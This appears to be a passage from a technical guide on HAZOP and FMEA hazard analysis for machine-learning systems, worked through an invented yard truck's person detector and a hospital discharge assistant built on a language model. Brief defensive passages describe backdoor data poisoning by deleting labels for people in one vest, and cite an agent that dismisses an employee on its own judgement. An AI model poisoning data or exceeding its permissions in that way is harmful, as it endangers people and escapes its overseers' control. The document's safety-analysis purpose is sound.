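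Molloy and McDermid also consider the objection that competent designers would find these faults without a HAZOP, and reply that such faults do reach vehicles on the road. That shows designers miss them, but not that a HAZOP would have found them. Molloy and McDermid chose their guide words partly to fit known failures, so the good fit is weak evidence about new ones. When they published the method, they had only begun to try it on a small delivery robot in a university building.

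### The scene and the camera

Committee members will mostly fill the causes column with conditions they have seen, such as rain or a dirty lens. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) provides a checklist of things that can go wrong between the scene and the output of almost any computer-vision system.

Their model traces how information reaches the software. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, and meets objects, perhaps several times. It then enters the camera, whose electronics turn it into data for an algorithm. Anything that causes a loss of information is a hazard, and the analysts record it at the location where it first occurs. The seven locations are light sources, the medium, the single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm.

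Each location has parameters, 52 in all. For the medium, for instance, they include transparency and the particles in it. Zendel and colleagues used the seven basic guide words and added ten for space and time, among them "where else", "close/remote", "faster/slower" and "temporal periodic", which means that something varies regularly over time. Some of the resulting entries apply directly to the yard. The examples below come from their paper and from the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* itself:

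| Location and parameter | Guide word | Entry | Possible case in the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources, position | Where else | Light comes from an unexpected place, and an algorithm trained on older scenes detects less | Yard moves a lamp mast after the developers have collected their images |
| Light sources, intensity | Temporal periodic | Exposure is out of step with a varying light, so brightness differs between images | Flickering lamp leaves some frames dark |
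| Objects, reflectance | Close | Reflecting object is nearer than expected, and the algorithm takes the mirrored scene for real | Polished tanker reflects a person from another lane |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern, and the algorithm confuses them | Row of identical posts beside a lane |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | Exposure is shorter than expected, and details disappear | Camera adjusts to a floodlight and loses a man in the shadow |

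The 17 guide words and 52 parameters gave 884 combinations. Some made no sense and others had several meanings, so the final list contained 947 entries. At least three authors covered each location, working separately before comparing and discussing their results. This took a year, including the meetings.

No yard operator would spend a year on this, but a committee can filter the existing list. The committee states what its system is for and where it will work, checks whether each entry could occur there, and rewords entries that are too general. Two members of the truck's committee could do this before the sessions, in about eight hours each at half a minute for each of the 947 entries. They would then check the test images for each remaining hazard. If a hazard is missing from the images, its entry describes what the data lead should photograph next.

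### How well the checklist worked

Zendel and colleagues tried this on stereo vision, in which software works out distances from how far each point shifts between the images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant and 552 not applicable, and could not decide about the other 106 from the test images alone. They then searched three widely used datasets for the 289 relevant hazards.

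| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoors) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoors) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (roads) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even the best dataset contained only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. Many effects involving several light sources, the medium or the sensor were missing from all three datasets. A high score on them therefore gives little information about how an algorithm performs in fog, for example.

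Zendel and colleagues then checked whether the hazards made any difference to the results. Experts outlined the hazards in the images, and the team ran six stereo algorithms and counted the pixels where the result was wrong by more than two pixels. They compared the error rate inside the outlines with the error rate in three control areas: a rectangular box of equal size over the same place, a box of that size at a random place, and nearly the whole image.

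For every algorithm on every dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was between 1.05 and 2.23 times that of the whole image. The random boxes had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the small size of the marked areas does not explain the difference. The boxes over the hazards gave results close to those of the outlines, so a committee marking its own images could often save time by drawing boxes instead.

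The road images gave the most erratic results. Their reference distances came from a laser scanner and covered only 46 per cent of the pixels overall and 37 per cent of those inside the outlines. Reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials disturb a laser as well as a camera, so the conditions that cause a detector's errors may also remove the data needed to count them.

The test shows that experts using the list can find the difficult parts of an image, but not that they find more with the list than without it, because no group worked without it. All six algorithms matched points using rules written by engineers, and none had learned from examples. A blank wall is difficult for software that matches small patches of texture, but it may cause no trouble for a detector that has learned the shape of a person. Such a detector may instead fail on a well-lit, perfectly focused image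 of a person in unfamiliar clothes.

### From WildDash to learned models

*Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) describes how the checklist, which by then had more than 1,000 entries, led to WildDash, a dataset of road scenes. A public benchmark uses WildDash to compare segmentation algorithms, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or person. The benchmark tests them on images with known hazards and on negative cases, which are images outside what the algorithm should be able to handle. The larger WildDash 2 is comparable in size to ordinary training datasets. Classifiers that detect hazards helped to choose the frames, so people no longer had to search all of them by eye.

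The truck's committee proposed a second sensor to measure distance. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the same conditions can disturb a camera and a lidar at once. The team added the laser emitter to the model, and five experts identified 136 lidar hazards, each linked to an entry for stereo cameras. The WildDash 2 hazard classifiers then flagged a likely camera hazard in 3,455 of about 41,000 frames from A2D2, a dataset Audi recorded with both sensors, and people checked the lidar data for each flagged frame.

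| Camera hazard | Frames | Lidar unaffected | Slight damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much light | 2,691 | 2,462 | 224 | 4 |
| Particles, such as spray or fog | 639 | 197 | 245 | 181 |
| Too little light | 125 | 42 | 38 | 14 |

The classifier was wrong about the remaining 48 frames, which contained no camera hazard. A lidar would apparently help the truck a lot with glare, since the lidar data were badly damaged in only four of the overexposed frames. It would help much less in spray, where the lidar data were severely damaged in more than a quarter of the frames. Werling and colleagues' calculation for a car with three sensors assumed independent errors, and the spray result is a good reason not to assume independence for a camera and a lidar on a wet night. The frames provide no evidence about darkness itself, because all of them were recorded on well-lit days and the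 "too little light" cases were dark objects.

In laboratory tests with an inexpensive lidar, a retro-reflective surface, which sends light straight back to its source, returned only a tenth of the expected points when it faced the sensor. High-visibility vests have strips of similar material, so the truck's committee should test the lidar on people wearing them. The tests covered one sensor at about 2.5 m, and other models may behave differently at 10 m.

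*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest example of using the checklist on learned models. It proposes that if a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the model's either, and it uses the checklist to decide which changes matter for safety. The paper starts with a version of 1,470 entries and keeps 954, removing those that an altered single image cannot represent, including the entries about time. Of 50 image changes available in standard software, 45 match an entry, and the paper tests eight, including blur, frost and altered brightness.

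About 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in the altered images in experiments. Hu and colleagues measured each change on a scale where 0 means people cannot see it or it improves the image, and values near 1 mean little of the original visual information remains. They used the answers to work out how much change people tolerate. For frost, the resulting requirement is that a model's accuracy must not fall when the change is 0.84 or less.

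They applied such requirements to 13 image classifiers and report finding weaknesses that other methods missed. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, failed to recognise the car in three of the eight altered example pictures, although people have no difficulty with them. This is better evidence for the yard truck than the stereo test because the classifiers had learned from examples. However, the classifiers had to name what was in an image, whereas the truck's detector must also locate each person.

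The developers could apply the same idea to the truck by darkening or blurring daytime images and checking whether the detector still finds every person that a human viewer can find. This wouldn't cover "late" or "intermittent", which need a sequence of images. Human sight may also be too low a standard. If neither a human viewer nor the detector can see a mechanic in dark overalls, the detector passes the test, but the truck could still hit him.

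### Overlaps, combinations and harmless deviations

Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that "no", "more", "less", "as well as" and "part of" overlap, and suggest that experience may reduce them to false positives and false negatives. Guide words also overlap in the CV-HAZOP checklist, where many cells contain only "See No" or "See Less". Merging guide words saves time, but committees can lose useful rows. In the truck's worksheet, a late report and an overestimated distance lead to the same impact at 2.7 m/s, but a lower threshold might fix the late report and would not help with the overestimated distance. Merging two rows makes sense only if they share causes and remedies as well as consequences.

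For the truck's detector, ten guide words, six parameters and four situations (day or night, dry or wet) make 240 combinations. At three minutes each, one node would take 12 hours, or four full sessions. Molloy and McDermid advise choosing a suitable level of detail and noting when a guide word only repeats an earlier result. Their worksheet for lane centring by camera has six parameters, which make 60 possible combinations with their ten guide words. They kept 26 and considered each on three kinds of road. None of the 26 uses "early" or "late", although a late estimate of a bend could take a car out of its lane.

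The study leader should record why she struck out a combination of guide word and parameter. Some cells in the CV-HAZOP checklist contain only the word "MISSING", so a reader can't tell whether the analysts found nothing or never finished. A short reason, such as "detector reports no direction", prevents this confusion and lets another member object to the decision.

Reusing earlier work would save more time. Molloy and McDermid note that civil aircraft engineers keep lists of known hazards and extend them when a design is new. The Airbus A380 has landing gear that can be steered, so its engineers had to consider landing with the wheels out of line. A company with trucks in several yards could likewise start each new study from its first worksheet, though it would have to check every situation again. Some entries in a generic list aren't worth that effort. For example, a committee studying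 a freight yard doesn't need to discuss the CV-HAZOP checklist's entry on relativistic effects from a light source that moves faster than expected.

Many deviations are also harmless. Molloy and McDermid show a picture of a level crossing where the software misses several partly hidden pedestrians but detects the one most at risk, and argue that the car would still behave safely. The truck's committee might say the same about a detector that reports only one of two people standing in the lane, since the truck stops for either. But if the reported person walks away, the filter's output shows an empty lane, and the truck may set off towards the other person. The recorder should therefore write "harmless while the reported person stays in the lane", because "harmless" alone would leave out the case in which somebody gets hurt.

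## Examining data collection, labelling, training and deployment

The HAZOP of the yard truck's detector did not fully explain some causes. For example, "few such images in training" could mean that nobody asked for the images, that the photographer never took them, or that somebody later deleted them, and each case needs a different remedy. To find out which happened, the committee has to study the steps the developers follow to build the model. It can use a HAZOP or a process FMEA, both of which researchers have adapted for machine learning.

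### HILLS: a HAZOP on three levels

Qi and colleagues call the method they tried on the underwater robot HILLS, short for a hierarchical HAZOP-like method for learning-enabled systems. The team starts with the whole system and works down. For the robot, they chose these nodes:

| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| System | User; hardware components; data transmission |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation |
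| Inside the model | Feature extraction; object detection |

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each round of training changes the model. Localisation, in which the robot works out positions, seems misplaced at the lifecycle level because it happens in the water, not during development.

A wrong label can cause harm only if somebody trains a model on it and then deploys that model on the robot at sea. Qi and colleagues therefore call such problems latent hazards. They list deliberate attacks separately, as threats.

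On the lifecycle level, three familiar guide words have new meanings. "Less" and "more" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" to an incomplete definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also added five new words:

| Guide word | Meaning in HILLS | Possible case in the truck's data |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong setting or data value | Box around a coat on a fence |
| Invalid | Invalid value or data flow, which may conflict with another component | Boxes drawn on full-size images but applied to smaller copies |
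| Incomplete | Incomplete data value | Box that stops at a mechanic's waist |
| Perturbed | External attacker has altered the data | Missing boxes around everyone in an orange vest |
| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data | Shape that could be a person or a shadow |

"Incapable" is probably the most useful addition. An annotator who leaves out a doubtful shape has made no mistake that a reviewer could point to, so a committee looking only for wrong labels would miss the omission. "Perturbed" is too narrow if the committee takes "external" literally, because the person best placed to alter the truck's labels is an annotator working for the company.

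Some of the rows for the robot look like this:

| Node | Deviation | Latent hazard or threat | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Wrong label | Low accuracy | Labelling mistake | Check the labels; keep reliability on critical objects above a set level |
| Data collection | Attacked | Data poisoning | Contaminated data | Check where the data came from |
| Data preprocessing | Part of data washing | Incorrect data ranges | Incomplete cleaning | Check consistency, such as the range of values |
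| Hyperparameter setting | Wrong setting | Unsuitable hyperparameter | User's mistake | Check the setting |
| Model deployment | Attacked | Backdoor | Disturbance in the input data | Use explanation tools on the input |

Checking the labels is the better of the two mitigations in the first row because it addresses the cause. A required level of reliability is only a target for the finished model, and the model could appear to meet it if the test data contains the same labelling mistakes.

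Data poisoning means changing the training data so that the model learns something false. It can create a backdoor, which is a fault that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. For example, somebody could go through the truck's training images and remove the boxes around every person wearing an orange vest with a certain logo. The detector might then find everybody except people in that vest, and its test score would look normal if nobody in the test images wore one. Checking where the images came from would not reveal this, because the images are genuine and only the labels have changed.

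Qi and colleagues list the backdoor under deployment, where an attacker would trigger it. But attackers often plant backdoors during training, so the truck's committee should also give the backdoor a row under labelling. Better control of the labels would not stop an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters only what the camera sees in operation, perhaps with a pattern on a jacket.

### Inside the model

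A neural network consists of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Qi and colleagues treat each layer as a node if the model has up to five layers, and divide larger models into functional blocks, as they did for the robot's detector. In one row, the model extracts features imprecisely because it has too few layers, and the remedy is to add more. In another, the learning rate is too high and causes "dying ReLU", in which units output zero for every input and stop learning. A third row covers pooling, which merges neighbouring values to make the data smaller and can lose detail.

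A full committee probably should not spend time on this level. A HAZOP needs a design intent for each node, but nobody writes down what a particular layer of the truck's detector should do, because training decides that. A developer would also try adding layers without a HAZOP. Qi and colleagues themselves say a team can skip the inner level if it has found and mitigated all the hazards on the other two, because they assume problems are easier to fix higher up. No team can be sure it has found them all, so it has to use its judgement about whether to skip the level.

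A model can still perform badly after a thorough study of its development. Explanation tools may show which layers contributed most to a wrong output, or reveal a backdoor. This could matter for a bought-in detector whose training data the committee can't inspect.

Some details of the layers also affect how the detector performs in the yard. Suppose a crouching worker at 12 m is 30 pixels wide in the camera image, and the detector halves the width of the image five times. Each cell in the final grid then covers 32 pixels, so the worker is narrower than one cell. The detector may still find him if it also uses the finer grids from earlier layers, and its developer can quickly confirm whether it does. It would be sensible to send the developer a short list of such questions and bring an answer to the committee only if it suggests a failure that somebody could notice in the yard.

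### Linking the levels

A study on three levels produces three worksheets, and the committee needs to know which rows are related. Qi and colleagues suggest starting with rows that share a guide word. For example, "no action" on the system level and "no localisation" on the lifecycle level both contain "no", so the team considers whether they are causally connected. Qi and colleagues also pair guide words with similar meanings, and guide words where one meaning includes the other, such as "no" and "part of".

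They admit that experts may use different words for the same cause, so the rule works only in an ideal case. The rule would fail on one of the truck's more serious hazards. The HAZOP of the detector recorded "more" distance because the software placed a man at 12 m when he was at 6 m. One possible cause at the lifecycle level is an "incomplete" bounding box that stops at his waist. The two guide words have nothing in common, and connecting them required knowing how the software estimates distance. A more reliable method is to number every row and write the lifecycle row's number in the cause column of the system row.

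The direction of the links is also confusing. Qi and colleagues write that a deviation on a higher level may be the main cause of a latent hazard on a lower one, but elsewhere they trace hazards of the whole robot to faults in its development. The second direction is the relevant one for the truck, because a missing box can cause it to miss a mechanic.

They also propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect events and each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events pointing to it. The calculation is easy to show with invented figures for the truck. Say there is a 20 per cent chance that the annotators skipped sitting workers. If they did, the detector misses 60 per cent of such workers, and if they didn't, it misses 10 per cent. The overall chance of missing a sitting worker is:

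0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

If the truck then misses a sitting worker, the probability that the annotators skipped sitting workers rises from 20 per cent to 60 per cent (0.12 ÷ 0.20). This result could help the committee decide whether to inspect the labels first. But if the first guess had been 5 per cent, the probability would have risen to only 24 per cent.

Qi and colleagues drew only part of such a network, covering several security threats, and they call the practical use of these networks with HILLS an open challenge. The probabilities in their example are illustrative, and experts would have to supply the real ones. The truck's committee could leave the networks out without losing much.

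### Guide words for data

HILLS has few words for what happens to data over its life. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, offers a longer set of prompts. SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) lists 24 properties of data and explains that the hazard is typically the loss of one of them. Whether a property has been lost depends on the use, since data that is recent enough for one purpose may be too old for another. Several of the properties suit the truck:

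| Property | Meaning | Possible loss in the truck's data |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Data follows one view of the world | Two labelling firms use different versions of the instructions |
| Traceability | People can link data to its source | Nobody can tell which firm labelled a bad batch |
| Timeliness | Data is as up to date as necessary | Images show the yard's old, brighter overalls |
| Fidelity | Data matches the real thing it represents | Simulated people never kneel |
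| Suppression | Nobody uses the data again | Batch withdrawn for bad labels returns at the next retraining |
| "Goldilocks" | Neither too much data nor too little | Thousands of similar daytime frames swamp the night images |

Suppression is one prompt that HILLS lacks. The developers may have removed the bad batch and trained a sound model, but if a new colleague retrains on every file in the folder a year later, the fault comes back.

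SCSC (2025), the previous edition, has an appendix of HAZOP guide words and another on machine learning. SCSC had earlier added the guide word "insufficient", along with the Goldilocks property. One reason to worry about data quantity is overload. In one system, a faulty transmitter filled a data link with random noise. The receivers' checks were designed for occasional errors, but there was so much noise that several messages passed the checks by chance every second.

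In 2020, a team ran a HAZOP using the guidance's guide words, and the facilitator realised that the team had overlooked some failure modes, including overload. They had considered what happened when the system rejected bad data, but not what happened if it kept rejecting data for a long time. SCSC mentions the study only in a footnote, so it is hard to know how much the guide words contributed to these omissions. The second omission is relevant to machine learning because a program that discards blurred images could remove nearly every picture of rain over a wet month.

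### The ML FMEA

Schmitt and colleagues, of the self-driving company Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, argue that a model should be sound if each step of the process that produces it is sound. They wrote their method because standards require careful development without explaining how to check it. For instance, ISO's technical report TR 5469 lists an FMEA "at the process level" but, by their account, gives little guidance.

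Their process has eleven steps: collect data requests, collect data, ingest data, validate data, preprocess data, train the model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate it and analyse feedback. "Ingest" means bringing data from different sources into one place. The template is a process FMEA with four altered columns, which Schmitt and colleagues have already filled in:

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
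| Pipeline step | One of the eleven steps |
| Potential failure mode of the model | Failure related to that step |
| Potential pipeline cause | Fault in the step that could produce the failure |
| Current best practice or process control | Known way to prevent or catch the fault |

The paper matches the cause column to the "effects" column of an ordinary process FMEA, probably by mistake. Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), a recorded presentation with audience questions, treats it simply as the cause column. The other columns are standard and include guide words, the effect on the larger system, the three scores and their product, recommended actions and an owner.

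The presenters say that severity should be taken from the FMEA of the whole system, and that occurrence figures from the process should be fed into that FMEA. This helps with the truck, because the data lead can estimate how often annotators overlook a person but can't be expected to know how hard the truck would hit them.

Three example rows concern preprocessing, in which developers clean and transform the data:

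| Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient data preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values | Standardise cleaning procedures |
| Incorrect | Insufficient data preprocessing | Incorrect normalisation or scaling | Automate feature engineering |
| Too little | Insufficient data preprocessing | Inadequate feature engineering | Document transformations |

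The failure mode is the same in every row and does not describe an error the model makes. The truck's committee would need to replace it with something like "detector misses people in dark parts of the image". The second and third controls also fit their causes poorly. Feature engineering means choosing or calculating the quantities that a model receives, and automating it does not correct a scaling error. Recording the transformations helps people find a bad one later but does not improve the features. A detector that learns directly from images needs little feature engineering anyway.

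### Four steps in detail

#### Collecting data

Schmitt and colleagues separate requesting data from collecting it. The truck's data lead may never have requested images of people sitting beside trailers. To prevent this kind of fault, Schmitt and colleagues recommend defining the problem clearly and consulting people who know the field, such as the yard supervisor. It is also possible that the photographer had the request but found nobody sitting there. For this fault, they recommend sampling a wide variety of scenes, including rare ones. The committee could make that specific enough to check by requiring 500 images of people sitting, from at least ten nights.

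Schmitt and colleagues also suggest automating collection where possible, to reduce human error. This would help if the photographer often forgot to record the time or the camera settings. However, a program can repeat one error thousands of times. If it saves an image only when the current detector reports somebody, it will never save images of people the detector misses. They recommend monitoring automated collection for anomalies, but someone would also need to look at images from periods when the detector reported nobody.

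#### Preprocessing

The most serious preprocessing fault for the truck could be a difference between how the developers' computers and the truck's software prepare images. For example, the developers might brighten dark images before training and testing, but nobody adds this step to the truck's software. The detector would then receive darker images in the yard than in the test, and its real miss rate at night could be well above 15 per cent. The developers can check for this by running the same hundred night images through both systems and comparing the results.

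#### Deploying the model

The paper lists six deployment failures. One is inadequate infrastructure, for which it proposes continuous integration and deployment, which automates software testing and release. Automation alone does not add memory or speed. The presenters at the Torc event gave a better version, in which an automatic check confirms before release that the model fits the available memory and processing power.

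For the truck, that check should include the time per image. The design intent allows 0.1 s to report a person who comes into view close by. A detector that takes 0.03 s on the developers' server might take 0.2 s on the truck, which travels 1 m in that time. If the developers shrink the model to make it faster, it may miss different people from the original, so they have to test the smaller version and not rely on results from the server. The pipeline allows for this, since the developers validate the model again after fitting it to its hardware and before it goes into the field.

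Other parts of the system can also mask the model's faults after deployment. The committee has already required the brake controller to keep braking until the truck stops. This makes the truck safer, but it may also prevent test drives from revealing when the detector loses track of somebody, so the developers should also test the detector on its own. Schmitt and colleagues recommend thresholds that a model must meet before deployment.

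Schmitt and colleagues also recommend a way to return to an earlier release. If the truck's developers do this, they must also restore that version's confidence threshold, because a threshold of 0.5 may not suit every model. The simplest control in the list is to leave online learning, in which a model keeps changing while in use, switched off. Schmitt and colleagues accept that this may mean more rounds of deployment and testing, but it removes the cause completely, which few of the other controls do.

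#### Analysing feedback

After deployment, the developers collect the model's predictions and outcomes, watch for changes in the data, and set ranges for safety indicators. Schmitt and colleagues warn that ignoring users can produce a model that does not meet their needs, and propose a dashboard.

Acting on user feedback can cause a safety system to fail. The yard supervisor notices every unnecessary stop, but when the detector misses a person and the truck happens not to hit them, the miss may go unnoticed. If the developers respond to her complaints by raising the detection threshold, the detector will miss more people. Any worksheet row about user feedback should therefore state that the miss rate must be measured again before anyone changes the threshold.

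The paper proposes regular scheduled updates as the control for delayed updates. A schedule may prevent the model from becoming outdated, but it also gives developers a reason to release a version they haven't fully tested. It would be safer to schedule regular reviews and update the model only when the evidence supports it.

### When the control does not match the cause

The mismatches also occur in training. For "incorrect algorithm selection", Schmitt and colleagues propose automatic hyperparameter tuning, which adjusts the chosen type of model but cannot show that another type would have been better. Their slides give more suitable remedies for this failure, which are to understand the problem, document the characteristics of the data, and compare several models trained in the same way. They evidently know the right remedies, so these mistakes are a reason to check the template rather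 than abandon the method.

A committee can test each control by imagining that it works perfectly and asking whether the cause could still occur. Schema validation, for example, checks that data has the expected structure, so a label file with a correctly formatted box on the wrong side of the image would pass. The control is worth having, but it doesn't belong in a row about wrong labels.

### Both methods on the truck's labels

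Labelling is a good step for comparing the two methods, partly because the ML FMEA's eleven steps don't include it. The paper mentions label cleaning briefly under preprocessing. At the Torc event, the presenters discussed labelling only in reply to an audience question. They said a team may blame insufficient training data when the data was adequate but the annotators had made systematic errors, and that a process FMEA could also help detect someone deliberately mislabelling images. The truck's committee would have to add labelling as a twelfth step.

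For the HAZOP, assume this design intent: annotators draw a box around every pedestrian, and each box runs from the top of the head to the ground, even if something hides the legs. Using the words from HILLS, the committee might write these rows:

| Guide word and deviation | Cause | Effect on the detector | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No: person has no box | Annotator overlooks a dark figure | Learns to ignore people in dark clothes | Two people label every night image independently |
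| Incapable: nobody can identify a shape | Image is too dark | May learn to ignore real people | Annotators mark doubtful shapes; test engineer counts them separately |
| Incomplete: box stops at the waist | Instructions say to enclose only what is visible | Truck places a man with a cart at twice his distance | Data lead changes the instructions and has the images relabelled |
| Invalid: box is beside the person | Somebody resized the images after labelling | Learns the wrong shapes and positions | Developer displays boxes on the final training images |
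| Perturbed: people in one type of vest have no boxes | Annotator removes them deliberately | Ignores people in that vest | Data lead compares missing boxes by annotator and clothing |

For the FMEA, the committee divides labelling into four steps. The current control for the first two is a reviewer's check of a random 5 per cent of the images.

| Step | Failure mode of the model | Cause | Current control |
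|---|---|---|---|
| Write instructions | Misses people sitting beside trailers | Instructions mention only standing and walking people | Reviewer, who follows the same instructions |
| Draw boxes | Misses people in dark clothes | Annotator overlooks them | Reviewer, who sees about one error in 20 |
| Review boxes | Misses people in dark clothes | Reviewer sees the first annotator's boxes and tends to accept them | None |
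| Export labels | Reports coats and tarpaulins as people | Program leaves out images without boxes, so the detector rarely sees an empty lane | None |

Both worksheets include the overlooked person in dark clothes, but the other rows differ because the committee approached the work differently in each study. In the HAZOP, it applied the guide words to the boxes and so identified the waist-high box that leads the truck to misjudge distance. In the FMEA, it went through the process step by step and so examined the review and the export, which the HAZOP had treated as part of a single node. Filling in the FMEA's control column also revealed a weakness in the safeguard, since a reviewer can't correct a fault in instructions she is also following. The example is invented, so it illustrates the difference in approach but can't show which method would find more in practice.

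The existing review would probably find some of the errors from a deliberate attack without recognising them as an attack. Suppose an annotator has removed the boxes from 40 images. The chance that a random 5 per cent sample contains none of them is about 13 per cent (0.95^40), so the reviewer has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one. She would probably take a single missing box for carelessness, add it and move on, leaving the other 39 or so as they were. To recognise the attack, someone has to compare the errors and notice that the missing people all wore the same vest.

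The company can benefit from both methods without running two complete studies. The ML FMEA template already has a column for guide words, where the committee can enter the words from HILLS and the properties from SCSC. Members can apply every word to data collection and labelling, where unfamiliar failures are most likely, and only a few to routine steps such as copying files.

### Using a template without merely ticking it off

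A filled-in template saves time, but members may agree with each row and move on. Schmitt and colleagues list its use as a "checklist" as a benefit, because it can show that the team has not skipped a critical step. That is reasonable for common faults, but a row such as "incomplete data can lead to an insufficient training dataset" is true of almost any model, and a committee could approve it without learning anything about the truck.

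The presenters' replies at the Torc event partly answer this. They expect each industry and company to have its own pipeline, invite people to adapt the template, and describe the session as a way for experts to think of what could go wrong. They also say that the method is not a "silver bullet" for unknown hazards and that a hazard analysis of the system must still come first. But the open template can't ensure that anyone adapts it. One practical rule is to reject any row that would be equally true of a model for reading X-rays. A row for the truck should name the missing images, the people affected and the person who will obtain the images.

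The paper says a completed template can support the claim that developers built the model "with the highest level of rigor". When an audience member asked how to judge the rigour of a mitigation, a presenter replied that the FMEA would not help, and that the requirement has to come from higher up in the system. The presenter's reply is more convincing, because a completed table shows that people considered a fault, but not that a 5 per cent review is enough to control it.

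The paper left a demonstration of the method's benefits to future work. By June 2025, Torc had spent several months trying the method on one of its models and was forming a group of organisations to compare and publish results. No published evaluation seems to have followed. Searches for one may turn up work by Younus and colleagues, who use "ML-FMEA" to mean using machine learning to automate an FMEA. One of their examples is a program from 2020 that predicts risk scores using data on 1,532 recorded failures.

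HILLS has been tried on one robot, and only part of that analysis has been published. Neither paper compares its method with an ordinary discussion among the developers, so a company can't yet estimate how many extra faults either method would find for the time it takes.

Both worksheets can also be useful after a failure. Qi and colleagues suggest using recordings of an accident to look for its causes, and Schmitt and colleagues suggest going back through the template to see which step the team had not examined well enough. If the truck fails to detect a kneeling mechanic, the committee can check whether anyone requested images of kneeling people, whether the photographer took them, whether the annotators marked the people, and whether a program later discarded the files. It should then check the same steps for people sitting and lying down.

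## Examining language models and agents

A language model is a learned component that produces text in response to text. An agent is a language model that can also act through tools such as email, a database or a program that runs code. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe a loop in which the model plans and decides whether to call a tool. If it calls one, the tool runs and its result goes back to the model, which plans again.

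HAZOP and FMEA are harder to apply to language models and agents than to the yard truck's detector. The detector has one job, which the committee could state in a few sentences, while a general-purpose language model might summarise a contract and then answer a question about a rash. *ARGOS* (2026), which deals with robots that take instructions in ordinary language, argues that hazard analysis based on a fixed list of functions fails when each new instruction can produce new behaviour.

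The output is also harder to judge. An examiner can measure whether a reported position is within 0.5 m of a person, but a letter can mislead by leaving something out even when every sentence in it is true. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, found that a single word in the request often determined whether Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote programs, got the program right. A good result with one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will handle another wording well.

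Most organisations that use a language model did not train it, so they can't ask the labellers anything, and the supplier may change the model without much notice. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists 15 failure modes, including "version drift", incorrect tool calls and reasoning that drifts over several steps.

Errors also build up when one request becomes many steps. If an agent takes 20 independent steps and has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole request correctly only about 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). Real steps aren't independent. For example, an agent that opens the wrong patient's record at the start may carry out every later step correctly but on the wrong record.

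### Finding the nodes in one deployment

A committee can recover a usable design intent by studying one deployment of the model instead of the model in general. Doshi and colleagues consider only agents with a specific task because they think nobody can state precise safety requirements for an agent with a very wide scope. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises developers to treat tools as separate components with explicit contracts and failure modes. Such a contract states what a tool accepts, what it returns and what it does when something goes wrong, which is most of what a HAZOP team needs to know about a node.

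An invented hospital serves as an example. It discharges 40 patients a day. A doctor types a discharge plan in ordinary prose, such as "repeat kidney function on Monday". An assistant built on a bought-in language model reads the plan and the patient's record, drafts a letter to the patient's general practitioner (GP) and lists the follow-up tests. The doctor approves the letter and the tests together on one screen. The letter then goes out, and the assistant orders the tests, about 60 a day, by calling the hospital's order program.

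| Node | What it covers | A deviation to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Doctor's request; hospital's standing instructions to the model | Part of: standing instructions cover only adults, but the patient is 15 |
| Retrieved material | Plan, notes and results that the model reads | Other than: model reads the plan from an earlier admission |
| Model output | Draft letter and list of tests | As well as: letter gives a diagnosis that isn't in the record |
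| Tool call | Patient number, test and date | See the worksheet below |
| Permission | Tests that the assistant's account can order | More: account can order any test in the hospital |
| Human approval | Doctor's decision on the letter and tests | No: doctor clicks "approve" without reading |
| Memory | Notes that the assistant keeps between tasks | As well as: memory still holds another patient's details |

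A committee can easily leave out an agent's permissions because nothing flows through them. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) describes a manager who asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent has access to every function of the personnel system, decides that dismissal is the best solution and dismisses the employee. A committee that examined only the model's output would have considered the risk of bad advice but missed the risk that the agent would act on its own decision.

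The design intent for the hospital's tool call could read:

> For each test in the discharge plan, the assistant places exactly one order, for the right patient, test and date, within four hours of the doctor finishing the plan. It places no other orders. It does this for at least 999 of every 1,000 tests.

At 60 tests a day, that allows one failure about every 17 days. As with the truck's detector, the hospital would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, or 50 days of orders, to show that the assistant meets the limit. It can collect these without knowing how the supplier trained the model, for example by running the assistant on old discharges with the order program disconnected.

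The letter needs a separate test, and published tests of such letters can be very small. In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025), one clinical expert rated summaries from three randomly chosen admissions for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The paper calls this part of its evaluation preliminary. Even if all three summaries had been faultless, the true share of faulty ones could have been as high as 63 per cent.

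### What people have tried on real systems

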